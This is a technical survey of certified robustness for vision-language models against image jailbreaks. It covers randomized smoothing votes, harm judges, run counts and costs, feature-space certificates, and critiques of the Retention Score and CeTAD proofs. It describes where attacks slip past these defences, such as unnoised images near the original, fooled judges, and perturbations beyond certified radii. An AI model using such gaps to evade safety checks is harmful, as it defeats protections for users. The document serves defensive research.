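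A judge can also err in the safe direction by flagging harmless replies, which lowers the harmless vote and makes the certificate's radius too small. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with people's labels on 6,642 replies from text attacks and found that many apparent successes were harmless replies that the judges had flagged. But people labelled only replies that an automatic judge had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how much harm that judge missed. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of request, and was often close to chance.

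*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that error rates measured on other models' replies can make the corrected figure badly wrong, especially if the judge is weak. The correction divides by $1 - f - m$, which is close to zero for a weak judge, so any error in the rates is magnified.

A cautious tester can avoid part of this problem. Setting $f$ to zero and $m$ to the highest plausible value gives:

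$$p \ge \frac{q - m}{1 - m}$$

The limit on $m$ has to come from hand-labelled replies, and its chance of error adds to $\alpha$. For the bound to show that most replies are harmless, $q$ must be above $(1 + m)/2$. If the judge may pass up to 40% of harmful replies, for example, it must call more than 70% of all replies harmless.

An even simpler method is to have people label the replies to the noisy images. If 100 out of 100 are harmless, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.933 and the radius at a noise level of 0.5 is 0.75, with no assumption about an automatic judge. Labeling this many replies for each certified request is laborious but feasible. The labels need to be correct only for replies to noisy copies of the original image, because the smoothing theorem limits how far the true share of harmless replies can fall when an attacker changes the image. This limit holds even if the attacker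 can fool the automatic judge.

### What the user would receive

Seferis and colleagues describe the certified radius as a sound lower bound on the robustness radius "for the original VLM", but the theorem covers only the smoothed system.

The votes are weak evidence of how the VLM behaves on a single run without noise. Noise at a level of 0.5 moves a 224 by 224 colour image by an L2 distance of about 194. The certified radii in the examples above are around 1 or less, so almost none of the noisy copies lie inside the certified region. The VLM can therefore give a harmful reply to an image close to the original while the vote remains nearly unanimous and the certificate remains valid. An attacker who submits that image directly to the VLM, without added noise, gets the harmful reply.

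The paper itself notes elsewhere that the smoothed function doesn't produce the same type of result as the VLM. For the harm version, this leaves open what a deployed system should do after the vote. If the majority is harmful, or the vote is too close to call, it can send a standard refusal. An attacker may be able to force close votes even within the certified radius, as Cohen and colleagues point out for classifiers, but would then gain only a refusal. If the majority is harmless, the user expects an answer, and the guarantee depends on which one the system sends:

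| What the system sends after a harmless vote | What the certificate guarantees within the radius |
|---|---|
| Only the label "harmless" | The label stays the same, apart from sampling error |
| The VLM's reply to the image without noise | Nothing about that reply |
| The reply to one noisy copy, picked at random | The reply is harmful with a probability below one half |
| A reply to a noisy copy that the judge passed | A limit that depends on how often the judge passes harmful replies under attack |

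A limit of one half is very weak for dangerous requests. In the example with a 90% harmless share, an image change of 0.4 could make 32% of the replies harmful without affecting the verdict. Sending only replies that the judge passed helps, but the protection then comes mostly from the judge, which could filter a single reply without a vote.

A developer can ask for more than a majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius within which the share stays above any chosen threshold $\tau$:

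$$R = \sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

If all 1,000 votes are harmless, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.993. At a noise level of 0.5, the radius is then 1.23 if a simple majority of replies must stay harmless, 0.59 if at least 90% must, and 0.07 if at least 99% must. Delattre and colleagues themselves certify a safety filter's decision that an input is unsafe. A filter only returns a label, so it doesn't have to choose a reply.

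The robot version also avoids the problem, because the winning command is the one the robot carries out. But the robot has to repeat the vote before every action. If it runs the VLM only once to save time, the certificate no longer applies to its actions.

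## How many model runs a certificate needs

Each vote in a smoothed VLM takes one full reply from the model and one label from the judge, so the compute needed for a certificate depends mainly on the number of votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number for image classifiers as 10,000 to 100,000 per input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. Each run of a VLM takes much longer because the model writes its reply token by token.

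### The largest radius that n runs can certify

The number of runs limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If all $n$ votes are harmless, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of $p$ for which $p^n$ equals the error level $\alpha$:

$$\underline{p}^{\,n} = \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

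With a noise level of 0.5 and an error level of 0.001, the formula gives:

| Runs, all judged harmless | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

At a noise level of 0.5, 1,000 runs can certify a radius of at most 1.23, even for a model that refuses a request next to every possible picture and so has no limit on its true radius. Each tenfold increase in runs adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of four times the noise level takes about 100,000 runs, though their formula gives about 218,000. Smaller radii take far fewer runs: at a noise level of 0.5, 40 runs can certify a radius of 0.5 and 301 can certify a radius of 1.0, if every run gives the same answer.

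*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without sampling, objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more runs. The formula suggests a modest increase, because $n$ grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$ for the same radius. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the number of unanimous votes required.

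### What happens when votes disagree

Seferis and colleagues derived a rule for how much radius a tester loses by using fewer runs. They start from a standard approximation to the Clopper-Pearson bound:

$$\underline{p} \approx p - z\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $z$ depends on the error level and is 3.29 for $\alpha = 0.001$. They put this into a simple approximation of $\Phi^{-1}$ and compare the average radius from $n$ runs with the one that unlimited runs would give:

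$$\frac{R_n}{R_\infty} \approx 1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Under the rule, 100 runs give 46% of the ideal radius, 1,000 give 83% and 10,000 give 95%. The radius from 100 runs should therefore be about 55% of the radius from 1,000 runs and 49% of the radius from 10,000. For LLaVA 1.6, the measured figures, averaged over all the harmful requests, were about 60% and 50%. An earlier paper on image classifiers, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), found that cutting the runs by a factor of 10 to 100 commonly reduced the radius by about 20%.

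The rule assumes at least 30 or so runs, and that the majority label gets more than 70% of the votes for almost every request. It also uses a factor of 1.64 for every request, which is only roughly right. The paper's formula gives a factor of about 1.3 for a request with 95% harmless votes and 2.5 for one with 70%. At 100 runs, the second request keeps less than a quarter of its ideal radius, while the rule gives 46%. The rule is therefore better for planning a whole evaluation than for predicting the result for one request.

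The match with the LLaVA measurements is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every vote had been unanimous, the formula for the largest radius would have given 61% and 47%, which fit the measurements about as well.

Seferis and colleagues also report that 80 to 100 runs lost only about 10% of the certified accuracy achieved with 1,000 runs, and about 15% of the accuracy achieved with 10,000. These losses are averages over many radii. At this noise level, 100 runs can't certify any request at a radius above 0.75, whatever the votes are.

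### Waiting time and total computation

The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a server can process many of them at once. Seferis and colleagues timed this on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Certification took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 runs, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. They don't say whether these times include the judge.

The time stays flat at first because writing a single reply leaves most of a GPU's capacity idle. Extra runs use that capacity, so 50 replies take about as long as one. Once the GPUs are fully used, the time rises roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Seferis and colleagues expect twice as many GPUs to halve the time, but the total computation would not change. At 1,000 runs, each request takes 152 GPU-seconds, whether four GPUs run for 38 seconds or eight run for 19.

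Seferis and colleagues caution that a commercial service may not have this spare capacity. Such a service already fills its GPUs by processing different users' queries together, so 50 extra copies of one query would displace about 50 other queries.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A tester who only needs to know whether a request reaches a given radius can often stop early, because a fixed number of runs has to be large enough for close cases, and most cases aren't close. Voráček gives the example of deciding whether a probability is above or below 0.4 when it is really 0.5. After 1,000 runs, the chance of a wrong answer is about two in a billion, so the remaining 99,000 runs of a standard 100,000-run test add almost nothing.

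Giving up early on a request that is unlikely to be certified can't produce a false certificate, but adding runs after a batch fails to certify makes one more likely. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) limits this risk by dividing the total error level among a few planned stages. The tester starts with a small batch of runs, then certifies the request, gives up or moves on to a much larger batch. With four stages and a total error level of 0.001, each stage may be wrong with probability at most 0.00025.

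Voráček's method lets the tester make a decision after every vote. It uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the probability of a harmless vote were exactly $p$. If that value is correct, the probability that the gambler ever reaches $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the tester can therefore rule out any value of $p$ against which the gambler reaches 1,000 units, and the error level stays at 0.001 however often the tester checks.

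A target radius of 0.5 at a noise level of 0.5 requires $p$ to be above 0.841. With Voráček's betting rule, the tester can certify the request after 55 unanimous votes, 15 more than a fixed-size test needs. But if the votes split evenly, the tester can give up after about 30.

Voráček compared the two approaches on small CIFAR-10 images, with a noise level of 1:

| Target radius | Average runs, staged method | Average runs, betting method |
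|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

A tester who wants the largest possible radius instead of a yes or no can still vary the number of runs by input. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) estimate $p$ roughly from a small first batch, then look up the smallest number of runs that keeps the loss of radius, compared with a full test, within a chosen limit. Inputs with nearly unanimous votes get more runs because their radius keeps growing as the bound tightens. On ImageNet at a noise level of 1, with the limit set to 0.05, this cut the total time from 962 to 250 minutes. A uniform cut to the same total time gave a slightly smaller average radius, 0.917 instead of 0.958.

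Chen and colleagues count the first batch again in the final vote, although its result decided how many runs to add. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, so the stated error level doesn't strictly hold. A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the first batch out of the final vote.

### Reusing earlier runs

Certificates expire when a developer changes the model, and starting again after every update multiplies the cost. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the old certificate when the change is small, such as storing the weights at lower precision. The tester runs the new model on some of the same noisy images and counts how often its label differs from the old one. If $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the rate of disagreement, the new radius is:

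$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p} - \zeta)$$

The radius falls only from 0.82 to 0.78 when $\underline{p} = 0.95$, disagreement is limited to 1% and the noise level is 0.5. Checking for disagreement can take 10,000 runs instead of 100,000. Ugare and colleagues report certification up to 4.1 times faster.

This method works poorly for VLMs that sample their replies at random. If random sampling alone made a model's reply harmful 5% of the time on every noisy image, two runs of the unchanged model would differ in whether the reply is harmful on 9.5% of the images. The tester would have to turn off random sampling or make both models use the same random numbers.

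In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) saved much more computation for CLIP. Used as a classifier, CLIP computes one embedding for the image and one for the text description of each class, then picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. New descriptions don't affect the image embeddings, so the team stored the embeddings of 100,000 noisy copies of each image and reused them whenever the descriptions changed. This cut the time per ImageNet image from 67 seconds to 1.44 and gave exactly the same certificate. The stored data took up hundreds of megabytes per image for each noise level.

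They also tried a version of Ugare and colleagues' method, which looks for an earlier set of descriptions that gives nearly the same labels. On ImageNet, this version made one CLIP model 1.68 times faster at the lowest noise level and slightly slower at the highest. Their fastest variant replaces the stored embeddings with random draws from a fitted distribution. It sometimes overestimated the radius, so it doesn't provide a proof.

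Stored embeddings would help much less with a VLM that writes replies. A tester who pairs one picture with 40 requests could encode the picture's noisy copies once and reuse the visual tokens, but the language model would still have to write every reply.

### Replacing most of the votes

Lin and colleagues avoid nearly all the noisy runs by running a classifier once, approximating its response to noise with a linear function, and drawing the votes from the resulting probability distribution. This cut the computation per input nearly tenfold on standard hardware and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They justify the certificate theoretically, but the confidence bound covers only the random draws, not any error in the approximation. A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, but smoothing noise is large. The method also needs a classifier's scores for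 each class, so it doesn't apply directly to a VLM's written reply.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. They calibrate a fast test on a sample of ordinary inputs so that it rarely approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, with a target radius of 0.14, the test needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000 and certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. When they also ran the full procedure on the images the test rejected, they certified 72%, with an average of 829 runs.

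The guarantee limits false approvals to 5% on average over future inputs, but does not set a limit for any particular input. It also assumes that those inputs, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration sample. That may be reasonable for a camera on a production line, but a jailbreaker chooses the request as well as the image, and can pick requests unlike any in the sample.

A developer can keep the ordinary guarantee with much less computation by smoothing a guard model, a separate classifier that labels inputs safe or unsafe. Each vote then takes a single pass through a smaller network, and no reply has to be generated or judged. CLIP took 67 seconds for 100,000 runs, or less than a second per 1,000, while LLaVA took 38 seconds for 1,000 on four A100s. The hardware may differ, so this comparison is rough. The certificate would cover only the guard's label, so the VLM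 could still write a harmful reply to an input that the guard wrongly labels safe.

### One evaluation set compared with every user query

Suppose a developer wants certificates for 1,000 harmful requests, each with its own image. The table uses the measured LLaVA times, with requests processed one after another at a noise level of 0.5. The last two rows assume that time keeps rising in proportion to the number of runs.

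| Runs per request | Largest possible radius | Time on four A100s | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 27 minutes | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 47 minutes | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 10.6 hours | 42 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 4.4 days | 420 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 44 days | 4,200 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the version with 1,000 runs costs about $84, plus the cost of having the judge label a million replies. A developer could afford to repeat it after every model update. The traditional 100,000 runs would cost about $8,400 and raise the largest possible radius by only about half.

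With an error level of 0.001, a set of 1,000 certificates may contain one false certificate on average. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%, the developer can set the error level for each request to 0.00005. With 1,000 runs per request, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.23 to 1.17.

Smoothing every user query takes far more computation, because the total grows with traffic. But a live system needs fewer runs per query than a certificate does, since it only has to establish which label has the majority. Cohen and colleagues did this with 100 runs per ImageNet image at a noise level of 0.25, and the vote was too close to call for 12% of images. That share fell to 4% with 1,000 runs and 1% with 10,000. If a system refuses whenever the vote is too close, some of those refusals would be needless.

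At 100 runs per query, a service would match the evaluation's million runs after 10,000 queries. At a million queries a day, it would need about 130 A100s running around the clock at the measured speed, compared with one or two for the same model without smoothing. A developer can't avoid this extra computation by certifying the evaluation set and then running the VLM once per query, because the certificates apply only to the smoothed system.

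A service could plausibly smooth a guard model on every query if the guard were as small as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier. Their 100-run vote on one image took 0.15 seconds on 2019 hardware.

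## Certificates on image features and harm scores

A harm vote takes dozens or hundreds of complete replies, and its certificate covers only a yes-or-no label. Some researchers certify a number instead, such as how closely an attacked image's features match the original's, or how toxic the model's replies are on average.

### Limiting how far an attack can move the features

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models*, smooth only the image encoder. Their method, Feature-Space Smoothing, encodes several noisy copies of the image and averages their features. The language model then writes a single reply from the averaged features, which saves computation and avoids having to choose among several replies.

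The method scales each feature vector $f(x)$ to length 1 and compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With Gaussian noise $z$ at noise level $\sigma$, the smoothed encoder $\hat f$ and the robustness score $S$ are:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+z)\big], \qquad S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+z),\, f(x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

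The score is close to 1 if noise hardly changes the features. The theorem covers every attacked image $x'$ within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),\, f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(S(x)\big) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

The proof reuses the argument that limits how fast the share of harmless votes can fall, because that argument works for any number between 0 and 1. Here the number is the similarity to the original features, rescaled to that range. The last step uses the fact that an average of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1, and it is valid whenever the bound is positive.

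Suppose the score is 0.9 and the noise level 0.5. For a change of 0.25, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, and subtracting $0.25/0.5$ leaves 0.78. $\Phi(0.78)$ is about 0.783, so the similarity is at least 0.57. Larger changes weaken the bound quickly:

| L2 size of the change | Lowest possible similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |

Xia and colleagues define the certified radius as the largest change for which the similarity stays above 0.5. In this example it is 0.30.

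### Making a frozen encoder tolerate noise

Most encoders learn from clean images, so noise lowers their scores and shrinks the certified radius. Retraining the encoder would help, but the developer might then have to retrain the language model to read the new features. Leaving the encoder's weights unchanged and adding components around it takes less work.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. The smoothed system adds noise to an image, denoises it, and classifies the result. The usual certificate holds however well the denoiser works, because the proof allows any processing after the noise is added. A poor denoiser makes the certified radius smaller.

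They trained one denoiser per noise level. The denoisers worked better when trained to preserve the classifier's original label as well as restore the pixels. When they had no access to the classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, and so produced certificates for commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of a standard classifier from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the weights. A classifier trained on noisy images from the start reached 52%.

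Later work replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. The generator normally works in many small steps, but here a single step is faster and lets fewer errors build up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show what a wrong guess about the noise does to the restored image $\tilde x$. If $u$ is the noise in units of $\sigma$ and $\hat u$ the model's estimate of it, then:

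$$\tilde x = x + \sigma\,(u - \hat u)$$

The error grows with the noise level, and the classifier receives images unlike its training images. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the noise patterns that most degraded its predictions, which raised certified accuracy on three standard image datasets.

A denoiser could also make harm votes more meaningful when the harm is in the picture, because a harmless vote would be less likely to result from noise hiding the harm.

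Xia and colleagues add a denoiser before the encoder and a second network, the mapper, after it. The denoiser has about 10 million parameters and learns to restore both the pixels and the features of the clean image. The mapper corrects the remaining errors in the features. It also learns to leave features unchanged when there is no noise and to preserve their overall statistics, so that they stay in a form the rest of the model can use.

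*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues) instead changes the text prompts of medical models that classify images by matching them to class descriptions, as CLIP does. It replaces the ordinary words around each class name with learned vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. The few-shot version learns these vectors in advance from noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class. The zero-shot version adjusts them for each new image to make the model more confident across 100 noisy copies of that image.

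These are the certified accuracies on images of nine types of tissue:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.8% | 11.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 31.0% | 14.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 41.0% | 16.0% |
| Few-shot prompts | 52.2% | 17.6% |
| Few-shot and zero-shot prompts | 74.8% | 45.6% |

The result in the last row is less secure than it looks, because the smoothing theorem assumes that one fixed classifier labels both the original and the attacked image. The zero-shot version learns new prompts for every image, so an attacked image would get different prompts and in effect a different classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover. The few-shot version avoids this problem by fixing its prompts beforehand. It beats the diffusion denoiser by 11 percentage points at a radius of 0.5 and by less than 2 at 1.5.

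Training and certification with learned prompts still took only 42 seconds in total, while training a denoiser took almost nine hours. In a follow-up, *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2026) concluded that adapting the image side is also essential. A VLM that writes free text has no list of class descriptions to adjust, so for jailbreaks, learned prompts would suit a guard model better than the VLM itself.

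### Certified radii and attacks on the same encoders

Xia and colleagues tested their method on three encoders, using 10,000 noisy copies of each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5:

| Encoder | Noise 0.25, encoder alone | Noise 0.25, with denoiser and mapper | Noise 0.5, encoder alone | Noise 0.5, with denoiser and mapper |
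|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Doubling the noise level barely increases the certified radius for the encoders alone, because heavy noise badly degrades their features. With the added networks, doubling the noise level increases the radius by about half or more. These networks were trained on photographs from the same 50 classes as the test images, so the radii could be smaller for screenshots or scanned documents.

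The radii are also slightly too large to count as strict certificates, because Xia and colleagues compute them directly from the estimated score rather than from a lower confidence bound, which they do use when they certify votes for comparison. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, would fix this but shrink the radii moderately. With 10,000 copies and an error level of 0.001, it lowers an estimated score of 0.9 to 0.881, and the radius in the example from 0.30 to 0.25.

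The encoders withstood much larger changes under actual attack. The attacker had full access to the encoder and the added networks, and searched for the image whose features were least similar to the original's. The table shows the share of images whose similarity stayed above 0.5 at a noise level of 0.5. PGD is a common attack, and APGD is a stronger version that adjusts its step size as it runs.

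| L2 size of the change | CLIP, PGD | CLIP, APGD | SigLIP 2, APGD | EVA-CLIP, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 58.2% | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

For CLIP, the certificates cover 37% of images at a change of 0.5 and fewer than 1% at 0.75, but neither attack succeeded on any image at a change of 1. For most images, the true limit lies between the certified radius and the smallest change at which an attack succeeded. The two CLIP columns show that an attack can overstate robustness. At a change of 8, the common attack fails on 80% of the images, but the stronger one fails on only 5%.

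Both figures are small compared with the perturbation budgets of jailbreak attacks. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 produces an L2 change of about 24, roughly 50 times CLIP's average certified radius.

### When a feature bound settles a decision

A feature bound can certify a decision if the decision depends on the features in a simple way. Suppose a system picks whichever of two texts is closer to the image. Let $a$ be the image's similarity to the chosen text, $b$ its similarity to the rival, and $\rho$ the similarity between the two texts. Xia and colleagues show that the choice can't change as long as the attacked features keep a similarity to the original features above:

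$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a-b)^2}{2\,(1-\rho)}}$$

If $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.3 and $\rho$ is 0.2, then $\gamma$ is 0.97. A robustness score of 0.9 guarantees a similarity of only 0.80 even before any attack, which is below $\gamma$, so this choice gets no certificate. A certificate would require a score above 0.986. A realistic score is enough only if the rival is much further away.

The measured results follow the same pattern. A small classifier trained on top of CLIP to keep the 50 ImageNet classes well apart had an average certified radius of 0.82, about the same as the 0.83 from a vote. That radius is larger than the one for the features themselves because the features can move a long way without changing the label. The results were much worse when the system had to find an image's caption in a large collection, where many captions are nearly alike. CLIP found the right caption for 56%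 of unaltered images, but at a radius of 0.25 no noise level gave certificates for more than 17%.

A developer could use this approach for an image guard that compares each picture's features with those of typical safe and unsafe examples. The guard would need training that puts the two groups of features far apart.

### What a jailbreak certificate would still need

A VLM's reply doesn't depend on the features in any simple way, so Xia and colleagues tested whole VLMs by attacking them. They smoothed LLaVA-1.5's encoder with eight noisy copies and used pixel attacks with a budget of 16/255, designed to make the model describe a different picture. Under the strongest attack, caption accuracy rose from 1% to 65% and attack success fell from 94% to 6%. In image classification, accuracy rose from 4% to 87%, though only to 35% when the budget was 32/255. Using eight noisy copies instead of one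 only increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

These are good results for a defence against misreading, but the changes were far outside the certified radius, and none of the tests involved a harmful request. The theorem also applies to an average over infinitely many noisy copies, and an average over eight copies can differ noticeably from it.

The main gap is that the theorem doesn't limit what the language model writes in response to the features it receives. A similarity of 0.57 allows the features to turn by up to 55 degrees in any direction, so a feature vector of length 1 can have a component as long as 0.82 at right angles to the original. Exact methods can't yet bound a language model of this size.

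The direction of the turn probably matters more than its size. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) estimates a "jailbreak direction" for each layer of a VLM's language model from 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals, and bases a defence on these directions. If a small movement along such a direction can undo a refusal, a certificate has to limit that movement specifically, but a cosine bound treats all directions alike.

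Xia and colleagues' tests show that similar features don't guarantee similar replies. Under one attack, the features of TeCoA, an adversarially trained encoder, kept a similarity of 0.61 to their clean versions, but LLaVA described only 17% of the pictures correctly. With the smoothed ordinary encoder, the similarity was 0.60 and the accuracy 71%. Xia and colleagues think adversarial training had already moved TeCoA's features away from those the language model had learned to use. Features can also change a lot while the label stays correct. When APGD changed images by 16, the similarity fell below 0.5 for more than 99% of them, but the small classifier on CLIP still labelled 86% correctly under the same type of attack, which was designed to move the features rather than change the label.

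Another gap is that Xia and colleagues certify the global embedding, a single vector that summarizes the whole image, while LLaVA's language model reads patch features. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025) describes the usual encoder as producing both this embedding and 576 patch features, one for each square of a 24 by 24 grid. An attacker might change a few patch features substantially while barely changing the global embedding.

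The theorem would also apply to all the patch features joined into one long vector, but the bound would constrain any single patch only weakly. If the patch vectors have equal length, the overall similarity is the average over the patches, so it could be 0.57 even if about 250 of the 576 patches had turned by 90 degrees and the rest hadn't moved. A tester could instead certify each patch separately if they divided the error level among the patches. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, which can affect the visual tokens that the projector produces.

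### Retention Score: a radius from average toxicity

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, start from the replies and so avoid the gap between features and text. They have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, make many pictures similar to a given image $I$. They show each picture $G(z)$ to the VLM with each of $m$ prompts, and a judge gives the reply a probability of being non-toxic, $M_{nt}$, and a probability of being toxic, $M_t$. The score for images is the average margin between the two, with negative margins counted as zero:

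$$R_I = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; \max\big(M_{nt}(G(z_i), T_j) - M_t(G(z_i), T_j),\; 0\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the random Gaussian input from which the generator makes picture $i$, and $T_j$ is a prompt. Li and colleagues claim that $R_I$ is a certified radius, meaning that no change to $I$ with an L2 size below $R_I$ can turn an originally non-toxic reply to any prompt toxic.

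The margin can't exceed 1, so no model can have a radius above $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. A model that refuses everything gets exactly that. The measured scores, averaged over generated pictures of faces, were:

| Model | Score for images | Success rate of a 16/255 pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% |
| GPT-4V | 1.206 | Not attacked |
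| Gemini Pro Vision, no blocking | 0.247 | Not attacked |
| Gemini Pro Vision, strictest blocking | 1.245 | Not attacked |

GPT-4V and three of Gemini's four safety settings scored between 1.19 and 1.25, so the score hardly separates well-protected models. Li and colleagues assigned zero toxicity to each request that Gemini blocked. The strictest setting therefore comes close to the maximum score partly because it blocks more requests, and the score doesn't show how many harmless requests it blocks.

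For the three open models, a higher score goes with a lower attack success rate. With only three models, the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six. A similar score for text, based on paraphrased prompts, also ranked the three models in the same order as a text attack did. The pattern does not hold within a single model. LLaVA scored lowest on pictures of men, which should make them the easiest to attack, but the attack succeeded least often on them.

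The claim of a certificate depends on a proof with two invalid steps. The first step infers a guarantee for each prompt from an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt scores 1.2 and another scores 0, so the average is 0.6. The second prompt may have been evenly balanced between toxic and non-toxic, in which case the slightest change could make it toxic. The theorem still certifies it as safe against any change smaller than 0.6.

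The second faulty step applies a result about generated pictures to arbitrary pixel changes. Li and colleagues use a known result about averages over Gaussian noise. Here it implies that the average score falls by at most 1 for each unit that the centre of the noise moves. In their method, the noise is the generator's random input, so the result limits how far the average score falls when someone shifts that input. But an attacker changes pixels after the generator has finished.

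In the extreme case where the generator returned the same picture for every random input, the average would be the VLM's score on that picture. The formula would still give a radius of up to 1.25, even if the VLM replied harmlessly to that picture but harmfully to one that differed by a single pixel value.

Even if the average were protected, a positive average would show only that some of the altered pictures get non-toxic replies, not that the original image would get one after an attack. Ordinary smoothing has the same limitation.

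This leaves an estimate of how toxic a model's replies are on ordinary pictures, without an attacker. It is a test result with no certified radius, but it can still be useful because it needs no access to the weights and took 33 minutes on LLaVA, compared with almost 17 hours for the pixel attack.

### CeTAD: smoothing a distance between replies

In *CeTAD*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) also replace the yes-or-no label with a number, a new measure of distance between the reply an attacker wants and the reply the developer intended. It is meant to catch differences that cosine similarity often misses. They apply randomized smoothing to this distance and add Gaussian or Laplacian noise to the model's internal embeddings. They present the combination as a guarantee against both pixel changes and changes to an image's structure.

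Smoothing a number is sound in principle. If a harm score always lies between 0 and 1 and has an average of $\mu$ over the noisy copies, the theorem behind Feature-Space Smoothing also gives an upper limit after a change $\delta$:

$$\text{average harm score} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With an average harm score of 0.1, a noise level of 0.5 and a change of 0.25, the limit is 0.22. However, an average of 0.1 could mean that every reply is slightly rude, or that one reply in ten is a complete set of instructions for a weapon. A vote on whether each reply passes a fixed threshold would distinguish these cases. The distance also has to be a reliable measure of harm, as a judge's ratings do.

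Adding noise to the embeddings roughly halved the success rate of multimodal jailbreaks in Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, with little loss of usefulness. The paper reports this as a measured result, without a proof. A certificate based on such noise would cover only bounded changes to the embeddings, so a guarantee for images would also need a bound on how far a pixel change can move the embeddings.

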